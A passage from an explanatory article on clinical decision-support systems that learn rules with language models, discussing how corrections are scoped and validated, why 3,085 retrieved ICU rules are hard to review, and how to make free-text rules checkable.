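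The check would still be useful for deciding what experts should read first. AgentScore drops rejected rules before anyone sees them, including any that are real discoveries. It would be safer to put the rejected rules in a separate list with the language model's reasons, and have an expert read a sample.

### Why a correction needs a stated scope

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, October 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a system that answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer drug trials. When an answer is not in the table and has to be worked out, such as the type of drug from its name, a language model writes a small program that serves as a reusable rule. The program can also reuse a correction.

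When an expert corrects some answers, the language model writes a new program to reproduce the corrected values. If there are at least six different values, the system holds back 30% of them to test the program. It accepts the program only if at least 90% of its answers are right, both on the held-back values and on the ones used to write it. For simple look-ups that can't be tested this way, such as matching drug names to types, the program has to reproduce 95% of the known values, which doesn't show how it will handle a new drug.

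The researchers simulated an expert instead of having a clinician use the system. They supplied the correct answers to 299 questions, and the system learned 24 programs from them. To test whether the programs had only memorized answers, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the corrections helped beyond the trials they came from.

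The corrections also carried over to questions they did not fit. The researchers had sorted the questions into 31 groups, one of which contained 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, drugs that block the growth of blood vessels. The system answered all 17 correctly before the corrections. Afterward, it applied a rule it had learned for a neighboring group to them, and their F1 score fell from 100% to 5.9%. The overall F1 score across 1,201 questions still rose from 77.9% to 84.9%, because 17 questions hardly affect the average.

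The acceptance test could not catch this because it checked the rule only on the kind of question the rule came from. Rerunning questions that the system had answered correctly might have caught it. Medical Heuristic Learning does something similar when it lists the patients whose results an edit changed from right to wrong. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve learned rules before the system reuses them.

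The expert also needs to state which cases and which decision a correction is for. "Asthma must not lower the predicted risk" is right for deciding which pneumonia patients can go home, but wrong for an insurer. If the invented hospital's laboratory changes how it measures urea, a corrected threshold should apply only to samples taken after the change. A program can test whether a correction applies only where it should if the expert supplies a few cases that it should change and a few similar ones that it should not.

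Ripple-down rules automatically set part of a correction's scope, because each correction is an exception that applies only to cases that reach the rule it corrects. A language model that reuses corrections wherever they seem relevant doesn't have this limit.

### 3,085 readable rules

*Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, November 2026) describes a system that collected rules on a much larger scale. It was designed to predict which patients would need intensive care again within 30 days. Language-model agents read each patient's notes, and another agent combined their findings into a summary with a risk score. When a prediction was wrong, a further agent looked for the cause and added a rule to a collection. After 5,000 patient samples, the collection held 3,085 rules and 1,899 example cases that the agents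 had judged correctly.

Those two numbers add up to almost 5,000, which suggests that each wrong prediction produced about one rule. If so, the agents were wrong about roughly three in five patients, and many rules may each explain only one mistake.

A clinician could presumably read any one of these rules, but reading all 3,085 would take about 17 hours at the speed of the clinicians in the Boston study, who took about 20 seconds per rule. Looking for contradictions would take far longer, because the rules form nearly 4.8 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues call the rules "physician-vetted", but they describe an AI agent writing them and do not explain there what the physicians did.

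Pathologists can maintain even larger sets of ripple-down rules because each correction has a fixed place. The intensive care system instead uses a similarity measure to rank its rules for each patient and retrieves the top five. A new rule may therefore push another out of the top five for some patients, and the doctor who adds it can't tell which from reading the rules.

The five retrieved rules only guide a language model that summarizes the notes. A neural network that nobody can read then makes the prediction from the summary, vital signs, diagnoses and other data. Adding the summaries to one such network raised its ROC-AUC only from 0.825 to 0.826, and made two tree-based models worse. A doctor could correct a dangerous rule and find that the patient's predicted risk barely changed.

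### Does a rule in free text cover anyone in particular?

A language model can write a rule that is easy to read and sounds right but is too vague to check, such as "Be cautious about patients who leave intensive care early while still fighting an infection." One doctor might take "early" to mean within a day and another within three, and they might also disagree about who is still fighting an infection. Until they agree on which patients the rule covers, nobody can count how many of those patients returned to intensive care or find which other rules overlap with it.

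When a rule is written as code, it is clear which cases it covers, although a reader may still have to check how missing values were handled. AgentScore normally treats a rule as unmet if a measurement is missing. Xu and colleagues replaced missing values with the average, so a rule about urea could cover someone whose urea nobody measured. In the Boston study, this method produced misleading rules about oxygen.

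Language models cannot yet reliably decide whom a description covers, at least judging by the model in the FD-SCoPE study. When the researchers gave it the whole trial table and a question in words, it missed about one in ten of the relevant records and found exactly the right set for 46% of the questions. When the same model wrote a database query and code selected the records, the set was exactly right for 84% of the questions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues point out that a missing trial is worse than a wrong label, because a reader can see the label and correct it.

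Language models could instead help turn a doctor's sentence into code. The doctor would check the coded condition, a sample of patients who meet it, and some who only just miss it. Some conditions, such as "seems confused about going home", may not match anything in the records. For these, two clinicians could separately apply the sentence to the same 100 patients. If they often disagreed, a risk figure printed beside the rule would mean little.
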